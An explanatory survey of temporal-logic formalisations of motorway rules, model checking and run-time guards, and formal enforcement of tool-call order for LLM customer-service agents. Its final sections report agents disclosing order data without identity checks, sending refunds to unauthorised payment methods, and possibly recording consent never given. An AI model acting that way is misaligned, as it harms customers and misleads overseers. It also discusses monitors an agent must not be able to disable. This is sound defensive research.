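German traffic law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. A driver can lose that room without doing anything wrong when another car cuts in. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) turned this duty and eight other motorway rules into formulas. Their formula for safe distance gives the driver three seconds to restore the gap after a cut-in.

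The group at the Technical University of Munich wrote the rules for autonomous cars. They argue that traffic law is imprecise because courts must decide cases on little evidence, whereas an autonomous car records the traffic around it and can apply a precise rule. In a later tutorial, *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues add that automated vehicles' software usually contains traffic rules only implicitly, scattered across many components. They want one explicit, central set of rules instead.

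### A grace period as a window on the past

With shortened names, the safe-distance rule is

G( same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in ∧ Y ¬cut_in ) → safe_distance )

A monitor evaluates the rule separately for every other vehicle within sensor range. *Same_lane* is true when the two vehicles share a lane, *ahead* when the other vehicle is in front, and *cut_in* while the other vehicle is crossing into this car's lane. The clause cut_in ∧ Y ¬cut_in is true only when the cut-in begins. A similar clause limited the ward agent to one call per episode. O[0,3] then stays true for three seconds, and the negation in front of it suspends the duty to keep a safe distance for that time.

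Suppose two drivers in separate situations are each travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, when another car cuts in six metres ahead at the same speed. One driver slows to 29 m/s between seconds 3 and 4, and the other does nothing. The figures in brackets are the gaps the rule requires at those speeds.

| Second | Other car | Duty | Gap if the driver slows | Gap if the driver does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
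| 1 | in the next lane | none | – | – |
| 2 | crosses the line | suspended | 6.0 m (11.1) | 6.0 m (11.1) |
| 3 | ahead | suspended | 6.0 m (11.1) | 6.0 m (11.1) |
| 4 | ahead | suspended | 6.5 m (7.9) | 6.0 m (11.1) |
| 5 | ahead | suspended | 7.5 m (7.9) | 6.0 m (11.1) |
| 6 | ahead | in force | 8.5 m (7.9): kept | 6.0 m (11.1): breach |

The interval includes both endpoints, so the duty is still suspended at second 5 and resumes at the next sample. At 25 samples a second, the driver would get an extra 0.04 seconds instead of a full second.

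Because the window covers the past, the monitor can always determine whether the duty applies. But the window only suspends the duty and doesn't require the driver to start falling back. A driver who first accelerates towards the other car complies if the gap is long enough when the three seconds end.

A driver who squeezes in behind another car gets no grace period, because *cut_in* refers to the other vehicle's movement. That seems right, but the definition also lets the three-second grace period restart. For *cut_in* to be true, the other car must be straddling a lane boundary and pointing towards the following car's lane. If it briefly straightens up on the line and then turns in again, *cut_in* becomes false and then true, which counts as a new cut-in.

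A recording that begins one second after a cut-in causes the opposite error. The trace does not contain the start of the manoeuvre, so the monitor reports a breach immediately. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) states the duty without any exception. Under that rule, both drivers in the table are in breach from second 2.

### Calculating the safe distance

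The formula treats *safe_distance* as a basic statement, but a program needs a calculation to decide whether it is true. Maierhofer and colleagues require the gap to be larger than

v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v·t

Here v is the following car's speed and w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, a and b are their respective maximum braking rates, and t is the follower's reaction time. The first term is the follower's braking distance, and the last is how far it travels before it starts to brake. The calculation subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle ahead because that vehicle also moves forward while it stops.

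The group sets a to 10 m/s², b to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. For two cars at 30 m/s, the required gap is

900/20 − 900/21 + 30 × 0.3 = 45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 metres

The two braking distances almost cancel out, so the result depends heavily on the other assumptions. A car approaching at 35 m/s behind a truck travelling at 22 m/s needs a gap of about 49 metres. The table shows how the result at 30 m/s changes when other researchers' values replace some of the group's.

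| Assumptions | Required gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues' values | 11.1 m |
| Reaction time of 1 s, as Esterle and colleagues assume | 32.1 m |
| Reaction time of 0.4 s and follower's braking of 6 m/s², as in the SanDRA system described below | 44.1 m |

A driver who follows at 20 metres keeps the rule under the first set of assumptions and breaks it under the other two, although the temporal formula is the same.

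The law does not specify which values this rule should use. Maierhofer and colleagues cite section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations and Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic for it. Section 4(1) requires a sufficient distance "as a rule" but gives no number. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Convention doesn't clearly define the distance either. Maierhofer and colleagues list the three-second grace period, the reaction time and the braking limits in a table of "user-defined" parameters and cite no court decision for them.

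Esterle and colleagues cite a 1968 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that passing a vehicle counts as overtaking even if the driver doesn't return to the original lane. The regulations require an overtaking vehicle's speed to be "substantially higher", which a regional court ruled in 2009 means at least 10 km/h faster for trucks. Esterle and colleagues apply that figure to cars as well, because they found no other.

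### How much the definitions decide

Seven of the nine printed motorway formulas have no temporal operator apart from the opening G. Their legal content is almost entirely in the definitions. One rule, for example, forbids driving faster than traffic further to the left. An exception allows a "slightly higher" speed if the traffic on the left is in a queue, slow-moving or congested. The group's parameters make this precise:

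- *Slightly higher* means less than 20 km/h faster.
- A vehicle is in *congestion* if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less.
- For *slow-moving traffic*, the limit is 30 km/h, and for a *queue*, it is 60 km/h.

As Governatori had objected, someone had to do this legal reasoning before writing the formula. The group first restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it.

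The temporal operators can still cause errors. Under another rule, a driver must not move into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join the motorway. The printed formula uses an F without a time limit for both the vehicle's entry and the driver's lane change. If a driver in the middle lane is behind a vehicle on a ramp that later joins the motorway, the formula forbids the driver from entering the right-hand lane for the rest of the trace. This hardly matters in a recording of a few seconds, but on an hour's drive the formula would count an ordinary return to the right-hand lane as a breach.

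### Testing the rules on recorded traffic

The group tested the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each vehicle was in view for several seconds.

| Rule | Share of vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.08% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 22.08% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 5.07% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.83% |
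| Do not impede traffic by driving slowly | 0.21% |
| Do not stop; do not turn or reverse; leave an emergency lane | 0% each |
| At least one of these rules | 63.44% |

The zeros show only that these three rules raised no false alarms, because the relevant situations did not occur in the recordings. The rule about joining traffic is missing because the recorded roads had no access ramps. The individual shares add up to 65.27%, barely more than the share of vehicles that broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2% of the vehicles can have broken more than one.

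Esterle and colleagues suggest that a breach rate close to 100% would probably indicate an error in the formalisation. A rate of 37% is harder to interpret. Many drivers follow too closely, and Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff report in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022) that too small a distance caused 16.1% of German car accidents in 2019. The parameters are also lenient, since 11 metres is a short gap at 108 km/h.

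A single sample with too short a gap counts as a breach, even if the driver otherwise behaved well. Drivers who come up fast behind a truck and change lanes late may account for some breaches, because the required gap grows quickly with the difference in speed. Others may come from cut-ins just before the recording began. The published totals don't separate these cases, and no lawyer judged the recordings independently, so the test can't show how often the formula gives a different result from the law.

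Results from other studies vary with their assumptions. Esterle and colleagues tested their rules on merging traffic in Germany and China and found that about one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. They observed many more safe-distance breaches than an earlier study had, which they attribute to including a reaction time. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues found few breaches in their 2019 paper, *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic*. They used a different safe-distance model, different parameters and a selection of traffic scenes.

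Frequent rule-breaking by human drivers is also a problem for an autonomous car that predicts their movements by assuming they obey the rules, but it doesn't prevent the car from following the rules itself.

### A score for how well a rule holds

Signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of MTL whose basic statements are inequalities between numbers, gives each formula a score called its robustness. A positive score means the formula is true, a negative score means it is false, and the size of the score shows by what margin. The score therefore distinguishes a driver who is ten centimetres too close from one who is ten metres too close, which a true-or-false verdict does not.

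In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (2021), Gressenbuch and Althoff score *safe_distance* as the actual gap minus the required gap, in metres. The score of a longer formula follows from its parts:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| ¬A | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A ∧ B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A ∨ B | the larger of the two scores |
| G[a,b] A or H[a,b] A | the smallest score of A in the window |
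| F[a,b] A or O[a,b] A | the largest score of A in the window |

A bounded "always" takes the minimum because it is false if its condition fails at any moment in the interval. Suppose the driver who slowed down continues at 29 m/s, so the gap grows by a metre every second.

| Second | Score of safe_distance | Score of G[0,2] safe_distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.4, the smallest of −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6 |
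| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6, the smallest of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6 |
| 7 | 1.6 | – |
| 8 | 2.6 | – |

A falling score can warn of a breach before it happens. Gressenbuch and Althoff use such scores as inputs to neural networks that predict when other drivers will break a rule. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the scores of the German motorway rules as rewards to train a driving program. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024), by Lin, Xing and colleagues, uses the same pattern of minimums and maximums to find when a planned path would first break a rule. Their program then changes the path as late as it still can. They also tested the program on a real car.

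The score of a whole rule is harder to interpret than the score of one inequality. A → B means ¬A ∨ B, so its score is positive whenever A is false. The safe-distance rule therefore has a positive score during the grace period, even if the gap is five metres too short. The score for *cut_in* also compares distances in metres with a heading in radians, so it depends on how the designer scales each quantity.

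### Translating written rules with language models

The Munich group wrote its formulas by hand, which takes knowledge of both law and logic. In *TR2MTL* (2024), Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke tested whether a language model could help write such formulas. They collected 50 traffic rules and wrote a reference formula for each. They then gave the model instructions, a list of operators and two worked examples, and had it translate the other rules.

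GPT-4 got 73% right when the examples included step-by-step reasoning and 44% when they did not. This was a March 2023 version of the model, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. In the error analysis of the better method, every formula was grammatically correct. The most common mistakes were wrong logical connectives, followed by wrong basic statements. For instance, one rule applies "at roundabouts and crossroads", where the "and" has to become "or" because no car is at both at once. Only the GPT models got this right.

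Manas and colleagues had already resolved some of the vagueness by hand. The law requires a speed at which the driver is in constant control of the vehicle, and the researchers replaced this with a speed below the maximum limit. This makes the translation easier, but the rule no longer covers a driver who keeps to the limit and loses control on ice.

The reference formulas can be wrong too. One of the two worked examples requires a car to signal "for t seconds" before overtaking, but its formula uses an operator defined as true if the signal was on at *some* point in that period, so a single flash would be enough. H[0,t] would require the signal to stay on throughout. A model that copied the example would repeat the mistake and still be marked correct.

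Later work has looked at how people can catch such errors. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that a grammatically valid formula may still have the wrong meaning, and that people without training in formal methods can't easily tell. It considers timeline diagrams and short explanations that link each part of the formula to the original text. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which translates traffic rules into Prolog, cites recent surveys that call for expert review.

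Another difficulty is deciding when a provision applies. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to labels for traffic situations. Without extra training, the model found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it chose were correct. For example, it often gave the intersection label to provisions that mentioned traffic lights, even if the text didn't limit them to intersections. Training a short prompt for each label raised the share of chosen labels that were correct to 76%, while the share of correct labels found stayed almost the same. Their system then writes driving requirements in ordinary language instead of temporal formulas.

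### Checking a language model's driving decisions

Language models can also choose a car's next manoeuvre, and the motorway rules can then be used to check that choice. In *SanDRA* (2025), Lin, Illing and Althoff describe a system that gives a language model a written description of the traffic and asks for its three best manoeuvres, in order, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane. SanDRA then turns the manoeuvre into a formula. "Accelerate" becomes G( acceleration > 0.2 ), and "stop" becomes F G standstill, which means the car eventually stops and stays stopped.

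The program adds the rules on safe distance, abrupt braking and speed limits to this formula. It then calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach at each step without colliding or breaking a rule. If there are none at some step, it rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next one. If all three fail, the car carries out a separate emergency plan, such as braking to a halt.

In one example, the user had told the car to drive faster as it approached an intersection. GPT-4o's first two suggestions would have led to a collision. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, was safe but broke the rules. The car was too close to the vehicle ahead and could not restore the safe distance without braking abruptly, so SanDRA chose an emergency stop. The conflict arises partly because SanDRA's version of the rule allows hard braking only as part of the emergency plan, whereas the original allows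 it when the gap is already too short.

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver that learns from stored experiences. The table gives the results for simulated dense traffic on a four-lane road, with 30 runs of up to 30 steps. Both versions of SanDRA in the table allow for every movement the other vehicles might make.

| | DiLu | SanDRA without traffic rules | SanDRA with traffic rules |
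|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 53.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Average steps at a safe distance | 12.1 | 21.4 | 27.7 |
| Average steps with no collision or breach | 8.0 | 14.1 | 20.9 |
| Steps spent on emergency actions | – | 7.4% | 26.9% |
| Average distance in completed runs | 94.8 m | 88.6 m | 70.1 m |

DiLu's step counts are low partly because almost half of its runs ended early in a collision. Comparing the two versions of SanDRA isolates the effect of the rules. The rules improved compliance, but the car made much less progress and spent over a quarter of its time on emergency actions.

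Lin and colleagues explain that most of the simulations began with too short a gap, so the car had to brake hard in the first few steps. SanDRA leaves out the original rule's grace period for cut-ins, but including it would not have helped, because the trace contained no cut-in. The rule would need a similar grace period for traces that begin with too short a gap.

They also tried stating the rules in the prompt for 800 recorded urban scenes, but this made it only slightly easier to find a safe manoeuvre among the model's first suggestions. The formal check took 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o and 0.67 for a small local model. Checking all twelve possible manoeuvres took less time than getting the language model's answer.

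## Checking an agent's possible futures before it acts

SanDRA calculates where a car could be over the next few seconds, starting from a single traffic situation. Model checking instead covers every run of a model from its beginning, including runs that never end. A program can check all these runs if the model and the rule together have a finite number of states.

### Searching for a breach of the heart-rate rule

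Suppose the ward agent also updates patient records. Each update takes four minutes, during which the agent can't call for help. When the agent is free, it calls at once if it owes a call, and starts an update only if it doesn't. A model of this agent has five states, one for being free and one for each minute of an update. The next heart-rate sample can always be high or low, so the model covers every possible sequence of high and low samples.

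To track the rule, the search adds the counter and the deadline register from the section on R2U2. The counter runs from 0 to 11. The register holds the age of the oldest unanswered trigger, which is 0, 1 or 2 minutes, or "none" if there is no unanswered trigger. An age of 2 means the deadline has arrived without a call. That makes 12 × 4 = 48 combinations for each state of the agent, or 240 in total. Only 18 of the 48 can occur because, for example, an age of 0 requires a counter of 11.

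The program starts before the first sample and lists every combination that could follow one minute later. It then does the same for each new combination and skips any it has already seen. With at most 240 combinations, the search has to end. Here it finds a breach:

| Minute | Sample | Agent | Counter | Age of unanswered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | high | free | 9 | none |
| 9 | high | update, minute 1 | 10 | none |
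| 10 | high | update, minute 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 11 | high | update, minute 3 | 11 | 1 |
| 12 | high | update, minute 4 | 11 | 2: breach |

This path is the counterexample. The patient's rate is high from minute 0, and the agent starts an update one minute before the trigger. A designer can use the path to see what to change. If updates take three minutes, the agent is free at minute 12 and calls just in time. With that change, the search runs out of new combinations without finding a breach. This proves that the agent keeps the rule in every run of the model, however long, whereas a monitor's verdict on the whole rule would stay "undecided".

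The number of combinations grows with the window. For a 24-hour window with one reading a second and the same two-minute deadline, there are about 10.5 million combinations for each agent state. If time is real-valued, there are infinitely many.

### Clocks instead of counters

Timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s, measure time with clocks instead of counting steps. A timed automaton is a finite graph with a few clocks that all run at the same speed. An arrow in the graph can require a clock's value to lie in some interval and can reset a clock to zero. For the heart-rate rule, one clock restarts at every low reading and another at the first unanswered trigger. If the second clock reaches two minutes without a call, the automaton moves to a bad state. A longer window changes a number on an arrow but doesn't add clocks.

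A clock has infinitely many possible values, but most of the differences between them don't matter. If all the limits in a rule are whole numbers, the program only has to track the whole part of each clock's value, whether there is a fraction, and which clock will reach its next whole number first. Once a clock passes the largest limit, the program can ignore its exact value. This leaves a finite number of groups of clock values, called regions, which the program can search.

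*TEMPORA* (Akshay, Contractor and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that translates a timed rule into automata and runs them in step with a model. If the rule has only past operators inside an outer "always", these automata are deterministic, so each run of the model leads to only one run of the model and automata together. Future operators inside the rule require guesses about what will happen, and each guess adds a branch to the search.

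### Why exact times are a problem

Satisfiability is undecidable for full MTL over infinite traces in real-valued time, meaning no program can always determine whether some trace satisfies a given formula. Model checking is also undecidable, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when a model that allows every trace includes a trace that violates the formula's negation.

The undecidability comes from intervals that contain a single point, such as [1,1]. In *MightyPPL*, Ho, Krishna and colleagues (2025) recall that such intervals can encode the computations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each time unit of the trace represents the machine's tape at one step, with one event per symbol. The formula requires every symbol to reappear exactly one unit later unless the machine has changed it, and a matching rule about the past prevents extra symbols from appearing.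 A time unit can contain any number of events, so the tape can be as long as needed. A program that could decide all such formulas could also decide whether any computation halts, which is impossible. Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell later proved that MTL is undecidable over infinite traces even without past operators.

Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is MTL without single-point intervals. It can require a nurse to come between 9 and 10 minutes after a call, but not exactly 10 minutes after. Alur, Tomás Feder and Thomas Henzinger showed in 1996 that this restriction makes the problem decidable, although the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

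Two of the earlier versions of the heart-rate rule contain single-point intervals. One uses O[10,10] *true* to require a full history, and in MITL, O[10,∞) *true* can replace it. The other uses O[2,2] to check whether the trigger occurred two minutes earlier, and the original version with F[0,2] is a better choice. With one sample a minute, single-point intervals are harmless because no window can contain an unlimited number of samples.

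### Keeping track of guesses

The older methods for MITL are hard to follow, especially when an interval starts after zero and has a finite end. *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Srivathsan and Vishwanath, 2026) gives a simpler method for determining whether any infinite timed trace satisfies a formula. The paper's "obligation" is a bookkeeping item, not a duty on the agent, so "entry" is a less confusing name.

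An entry has three parts: a formula, its age and a waiting time. Suppose a nurse must come one to three minutes after each call, which is written as F[1,3] *nurse* at the time of the call. When a call occurs, the program picks a waiting time until the nurse comes, such as 2.1 minutes, and creates the entry (F[1,3] *nurse*, 0, 2.1). As time passes, the age goes up and the waiting time goes down by the same amount. If the nurse doesn't come when the waiting time reaches zero, this branch of the search fails. The search covers all possible waiting times.

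If every call added an entry, their number could grow without limit. Two rules prevent this by comparing the newest entry with the one before it:

1. If the old entry's waiting time is within the interval, its guess also works for the new call. The program removes the new entry.
2. Otherwise, if the old entry's age plus the new waiting time is within the interval, the new guess also works for the old call. The program gives the old entry the new waiting time and removes the new entry.

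If neither rule applies, the program keeps both entries. The table below uses the times from the paper's worked example, with calls and a nurse in place of its abstract events.

| Minute | Event | Old entry: age, waiting time | New guess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | call | – | 2.1 | keep the new entry |
| 1.5 | call | 1.2, 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 is too soon, but 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6 is allowed: change the old waiting time to 1.4 |
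| 1.8 | call | 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 is allowed: remove the new entry |
| 2.9 | nurse comes | 2.6, 0 | – | the entry is complete |

One entry is enough for all three calls, and the nurse comes 2.6, 1.4 and 1.1 minutes after them. Changing a guess can't invalidate an earlier removal. If a visit is at most three minutes after the oldest call and at least one minute after the newest, it is also on time for every call in between.

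A monitor can't save memory this way, because at minute 1.5 it doesn't know when the nurse will come.

For F[l,u], the program needs at most 2 + 2⌈l/(u − l)⌉ entries at once, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If two entries survive, the old guess is less than l away and the new guess is more than u after the old entry began. So of any three surviving entries, the first and last began more than u − l apart. No entry lasts longer than u, which limits how many can exist at once.

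| Interval | Maximum number of entries |
|---|---|
| [0,2] | 2 |
| [1,3] | 4 |
| [10,12] | 12 |
| [100,101] | 202 |
| [10,10] | no limit |

The method needs intervals of nonzero width, as the last row shows. When u equals l, the formula divides by zero, and two calls at different times can never share a visit.

The program doesn't need to guess for an "always" requirement. The waiting time is how much longer the program must check the condition, and the program merges entries whose intervals overlap. An "eventually" requirement without a deadline has no waiting time, and the program keeps only its oldest and newest entries. If it kept only the newest, it could postpone the event forever by replacing the entry each time.

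To find breaches, a program would look for a run of the model that satisfies the *negation* of the rule. For the heart-rate rule, the negation is that at some point the rate is high for ten minutes and there is no call from minute 10 to minute 12 of that period. Under the paper's limits, this takes at most nine entries. The program can then group the ages and waiting times into regions and search a finite graph. This method is simpler than earlier ones, but like them it needs exponential memory in the worst case.

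### What current tools can check

Srivathsan and Vishwanath leave building a tool to future work, so there are no running times for their method. The closest figures come from TEMPORA, which Srivathsan also worked on. It uses a related idea, clocks that count down to a guessed event, but chooses the guesses differently.

Akshay and colleagues first tested TEMPORA without a model, checking whether any trace satisfies each of 72 formulas. They compared it with MightyL, a 2017 tool that doesn't support past operators. On the formulas that both tools support, TEMPORA was always faster for finite traces and faster on all but two for infinite traces. MightyL's search timed out or crashed on 18 formulas for infinite traces, while TEMPORA's timed out on four. On a formula that requires a grant four to five time units after every request, TEMPORA took 4 milliseconds, and MightyL had no result after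 five minutes.

A formula with three nested "since" operators, which refer to the past, took 30 milliseconds with the interval [1,2] on each operator. The same formula with "until", which refers to the future, took 9 seconds and needed about 230 times as many stored nodes. This is another reason to write triggers about the past where possible.

The group also checked two textbook models. In Fischer's protocol, several processes use timed delays to take turns with a shared resource. In the dining philosophers problem, each philosopher needs two forks and shares one with each neighbour.

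| Model | Rule | Stored nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer, 3 processes | after a request, process 1 waits for its turn within 20 units | 32,817 | 0.22 s |
| Fischer, 4 processes | the same | 449,108 | 5.7 s |
| Fischer, 5 processes | two processes never use the resource at once | 527,829 | 15.5 s |
| Fischer, 6 processes | as in the first row, but within 5 units | 362 | 0.005 s |
| 8 philosophers | someone eats within 20 units | 371 | 0.006 s |

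Adding a fourth process made the search 26 times as long, although the rule was the same. The size of the model can therefore matter much more than the rule. TEMPORA found the philosophers' rule to be false, which can be quick because one counterexample is enough. The search for the five-unit rule with six processes probably also stopped at a counterexample, although Akshay and colleagues report that the rule is true. Proving it true would require searching the whole model, and 362 nodes seem far too few when five processes needed over half a million.

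Ho and colleagues' own tool, MightyPPL, instead produces ordinary timed automata for existing model checkers such as UPPAAL. It also supports rules that MITL can't express, such as one requiring a driver to collect an order and then deliver it, all within 15 minutes. In some tests, it was over a hundred times as fast as MightyL.

### Blocking a step before it is too late

A model can also be used while the agent is running. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies guards, which decide after each step which next states to allow. Ideally, a guard prevents every breach, allows all lawful behaviour and never leaves the system without a next step.

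A guard with limited lookahead can let an agent reach a point where every action is blocked. Suppose an agent can either stay ready or start a procedure that it can't interrupt and that breaks a rule at its third step. A guard that checks three steps ahead blocks the procedure, but one that checks only two steps ahead detects no breach and lets it start. One step later, every continuation leads to a breach within two steps, so the guard blocks them all and the system is stuck.

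For many rules with deadlines, designers can avoid this by calculating the doomed states in advance. They start with a list of the states that break the rule, then add every state whose next states are all on the list, repeating this until the list stops growing. The guard then only has to check whether the next state is on the list. This works for the heart-rate rule if each state includes the counter and the age of the trigger.

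However, the calculation assumes that the guard can block any transition, including a high heart-rate reading. When the agent is about to start a four-minute update at minute 9, the guard allows it because the next sample might be low, which makes one continuation lawful. If the sample is high, it is too late to prevent a breach. A safer calculation would also mark a state as doomed if some reading could lead to a breach whatever the agent does. With this change, the guard blocks a four-minute update only when the counter is at 10.

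The safer calculation also shows what happens when the required act takes longer than the time allowed. Suppose a call counts only once it connects, which takes three minutes. If the agent dials at the trigger, it will miss the two-minute deadline. The guard can make it dial one minute earlier, after ten high samples, but some of those calls will be unnecessary. If the agent can't dial before the trigger, every state from the start is doomed, and no guard can enforce the duty. Someone has to extend the deadline or find a faster way to call. A duty is easier to handle when the agent's own choice creates it. If an order must leave within two days and packing takes three, the guard can make the agent refuse the order.

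### Duties without a deadline

"Call eventually" is a liveness property, and Alechina and colleagues prove that guards can't in general enforce such duties perfectly. If a guard blocks only steps that make the duty impossible to fulfil, the agent can keep waiting forever. A guard can enforce the duty by forcing a call at some point, but this in effect adds a deadline, which rules out lawful runs in which the agent would have called later.

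The paper proposes enforcing these duties with a limited lookahead, in which the guard allows a step only if the required act can still happen within the steps it checks. But looking further ahead can make this guard worse. The paper gives an example with two states, which could stand for "not called" and "called". The agent must call immediately if the lookahead is one, but if it is two, the agent may wait because it could still call at the next step. This is true at every step, so the agent never has to call. The paper suggests that designers can use the number of states as the lookahead for this kind of duty, but in this example that would be two, which lets the agent wait forever. A deadline fixed in advance avoids the problem because it doesn't move each time the agent waits.

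### When the agent doesn't match its model

All these results depend on the model of the agent and its environment. The proof for three-minute updates assumes that no update takes four minutes and that the agent always calls when it is free and owes a call. Alechina and colleagues assume a finite model of everything the agents can do. Engineers can often write such a model for a thermostat or a communication protocol. But nobody can list the states in which an agent that runs on a language model will decide to call, and in an open environment other people and programs can do things that the engineers' model left out.

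If a more cautious model let the agent call or not call at any time, the search would immediately find a run in which it never calls, which is correct but not useful. Blocking every other action wouldn't help either, since an agent whose only permitted action is to call might still do nothing.

One solution is to prove the rule for a simpler component, such as a separate monitor that makes the call if the agent has not. The proof would hold whatever the agent did, as long as the agent could not switch the monitor off or block its telephone line. If the agent must act itself, a monitor can check the model's assumptions instead. On the ward, it could raise an alarm as soon as an update enters its fourth minute, though the call might already be late by then.

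## Customer-service agents: rules on the order of tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers give it tools, which are functions that do things like look up an order or issue a refund. The model requests a tool by writing a tool call, which consists of the function's name and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. A model that works in this loop is called a tool-calling agent.

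A customer-service agent's tool calls are easy to record in order as a trace. A program can check a rule against this trace without any information about how the agent makes decisions, which is hard to model. If the program runs between the model and the tools, it can also reject a call before it takes effect.

Much of the research on such checks uses τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer and another acts as the agent, which has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state.

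### Identifying the customer first

The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In one task, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera and gives an order number. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues first ran this task with DynaGuard, a separate language model that judges calls against the written policy (*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, 2025). The agent still looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking who was asking.

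Their own system, Agent-C, uses formal rules instead. Its main building blocks are *before*, which requires one call to precede another, and *after*, which requires one call to follow another. The rule for this case requires a search for the customer before any order lookup. The search must have found a customer, that customer must own the order, and the order must exist. Without the comparison of owners, the rule is

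G( order_lookup → Y O customer_found )

The Y requires the search to come strictly earlier. An *after* rule has the form G( open → X F close ), which requires every opened file to be closed at some later step.

Agent-C handles Sofia Li's request as follows:

1. The model writes a call that looks up the order.
2. Agent-C provisionally adds the call to the trace. It translates the trace and the rules into a formula for a constraint solver, a program that determines whether anything could make a formula true.
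3. The solver looks for a continuation of the trace that satisfies the rules. There is none, because no future search can come before this lookup.
4. Agent-C discards the call, and the model tries again.
5. The model searches for the customer by email, which the rules allow.
6. The model looks up the order again. The customer owns it, so Agent-C lets the call through.

The solver performs the satisfiability check that the Linköping helicopter's monitor omitted. An *after* rule rarely leads to a rejection, since the required call could still follow. Agent-C checks these rules again when the model stops calling tools. If a required call is still missing, the run ends with an error status. Agent-C's proof of compliance covers only runs that end without an error status.

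How Agent-C discards a call depends on the model. If the weights are public, Agent-C can intervene during generation. It checks the type of each argument as the model writes it and runs the solver once the call is complete. After a rejection, it rewinds the model to the start of the call and makes the same choice less likely. The providers of Claude and GPT-5 don't expose the probabilities that this requires, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded on 42.1% of retail tasks with rewinding and 36.5% with repeated prompting. Repeated prompting also took about two thirds more output.

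### Why conformance is built in

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 ordinary tasks from τ-bench. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. *Conformance* is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule. *Utility* is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule.

Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised the conformance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 77.4% to 100% and that of GPT-5 from 83.7% to 100%. The published totals for utility rise from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The separate results, without and with Agent-C, are:

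| | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Utility | Adversarial tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |

The published totals for utility don't follow from these results. Weighting the results in the table by the number of tasks gives a rise in utility from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. That is about three points for each model, while the published totals give gains of 3.4 points for Claude and 4.5 for GPT-5.

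The 100% is largely a result of the design. Agent-C rejects every call that breaks one of its rules, so a trace of accepted calls can't contain a violation of those rules. An agent that never called a tool would also break no *before* rule. The figure shows that the software works, but it doesn't show that the rules capture the policy.

Some of the rules are weaker than the policy. For example, the policy requires a refund to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account, although the customer had paid by credit card. The rule prevents this, but it accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so a nonexistent gift card would pass unless the refund tool does its own check.

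The policy also requires the customer's explicit consent before the agent changes an order. To make consent visible in the trace, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called *action_confirmed*, which the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed. The rule can then check that this call came before the change. But an agent that recorded consent without asking the customer would still conform. No temporal operator can fix this, because the problem is in how the trace is labelled.

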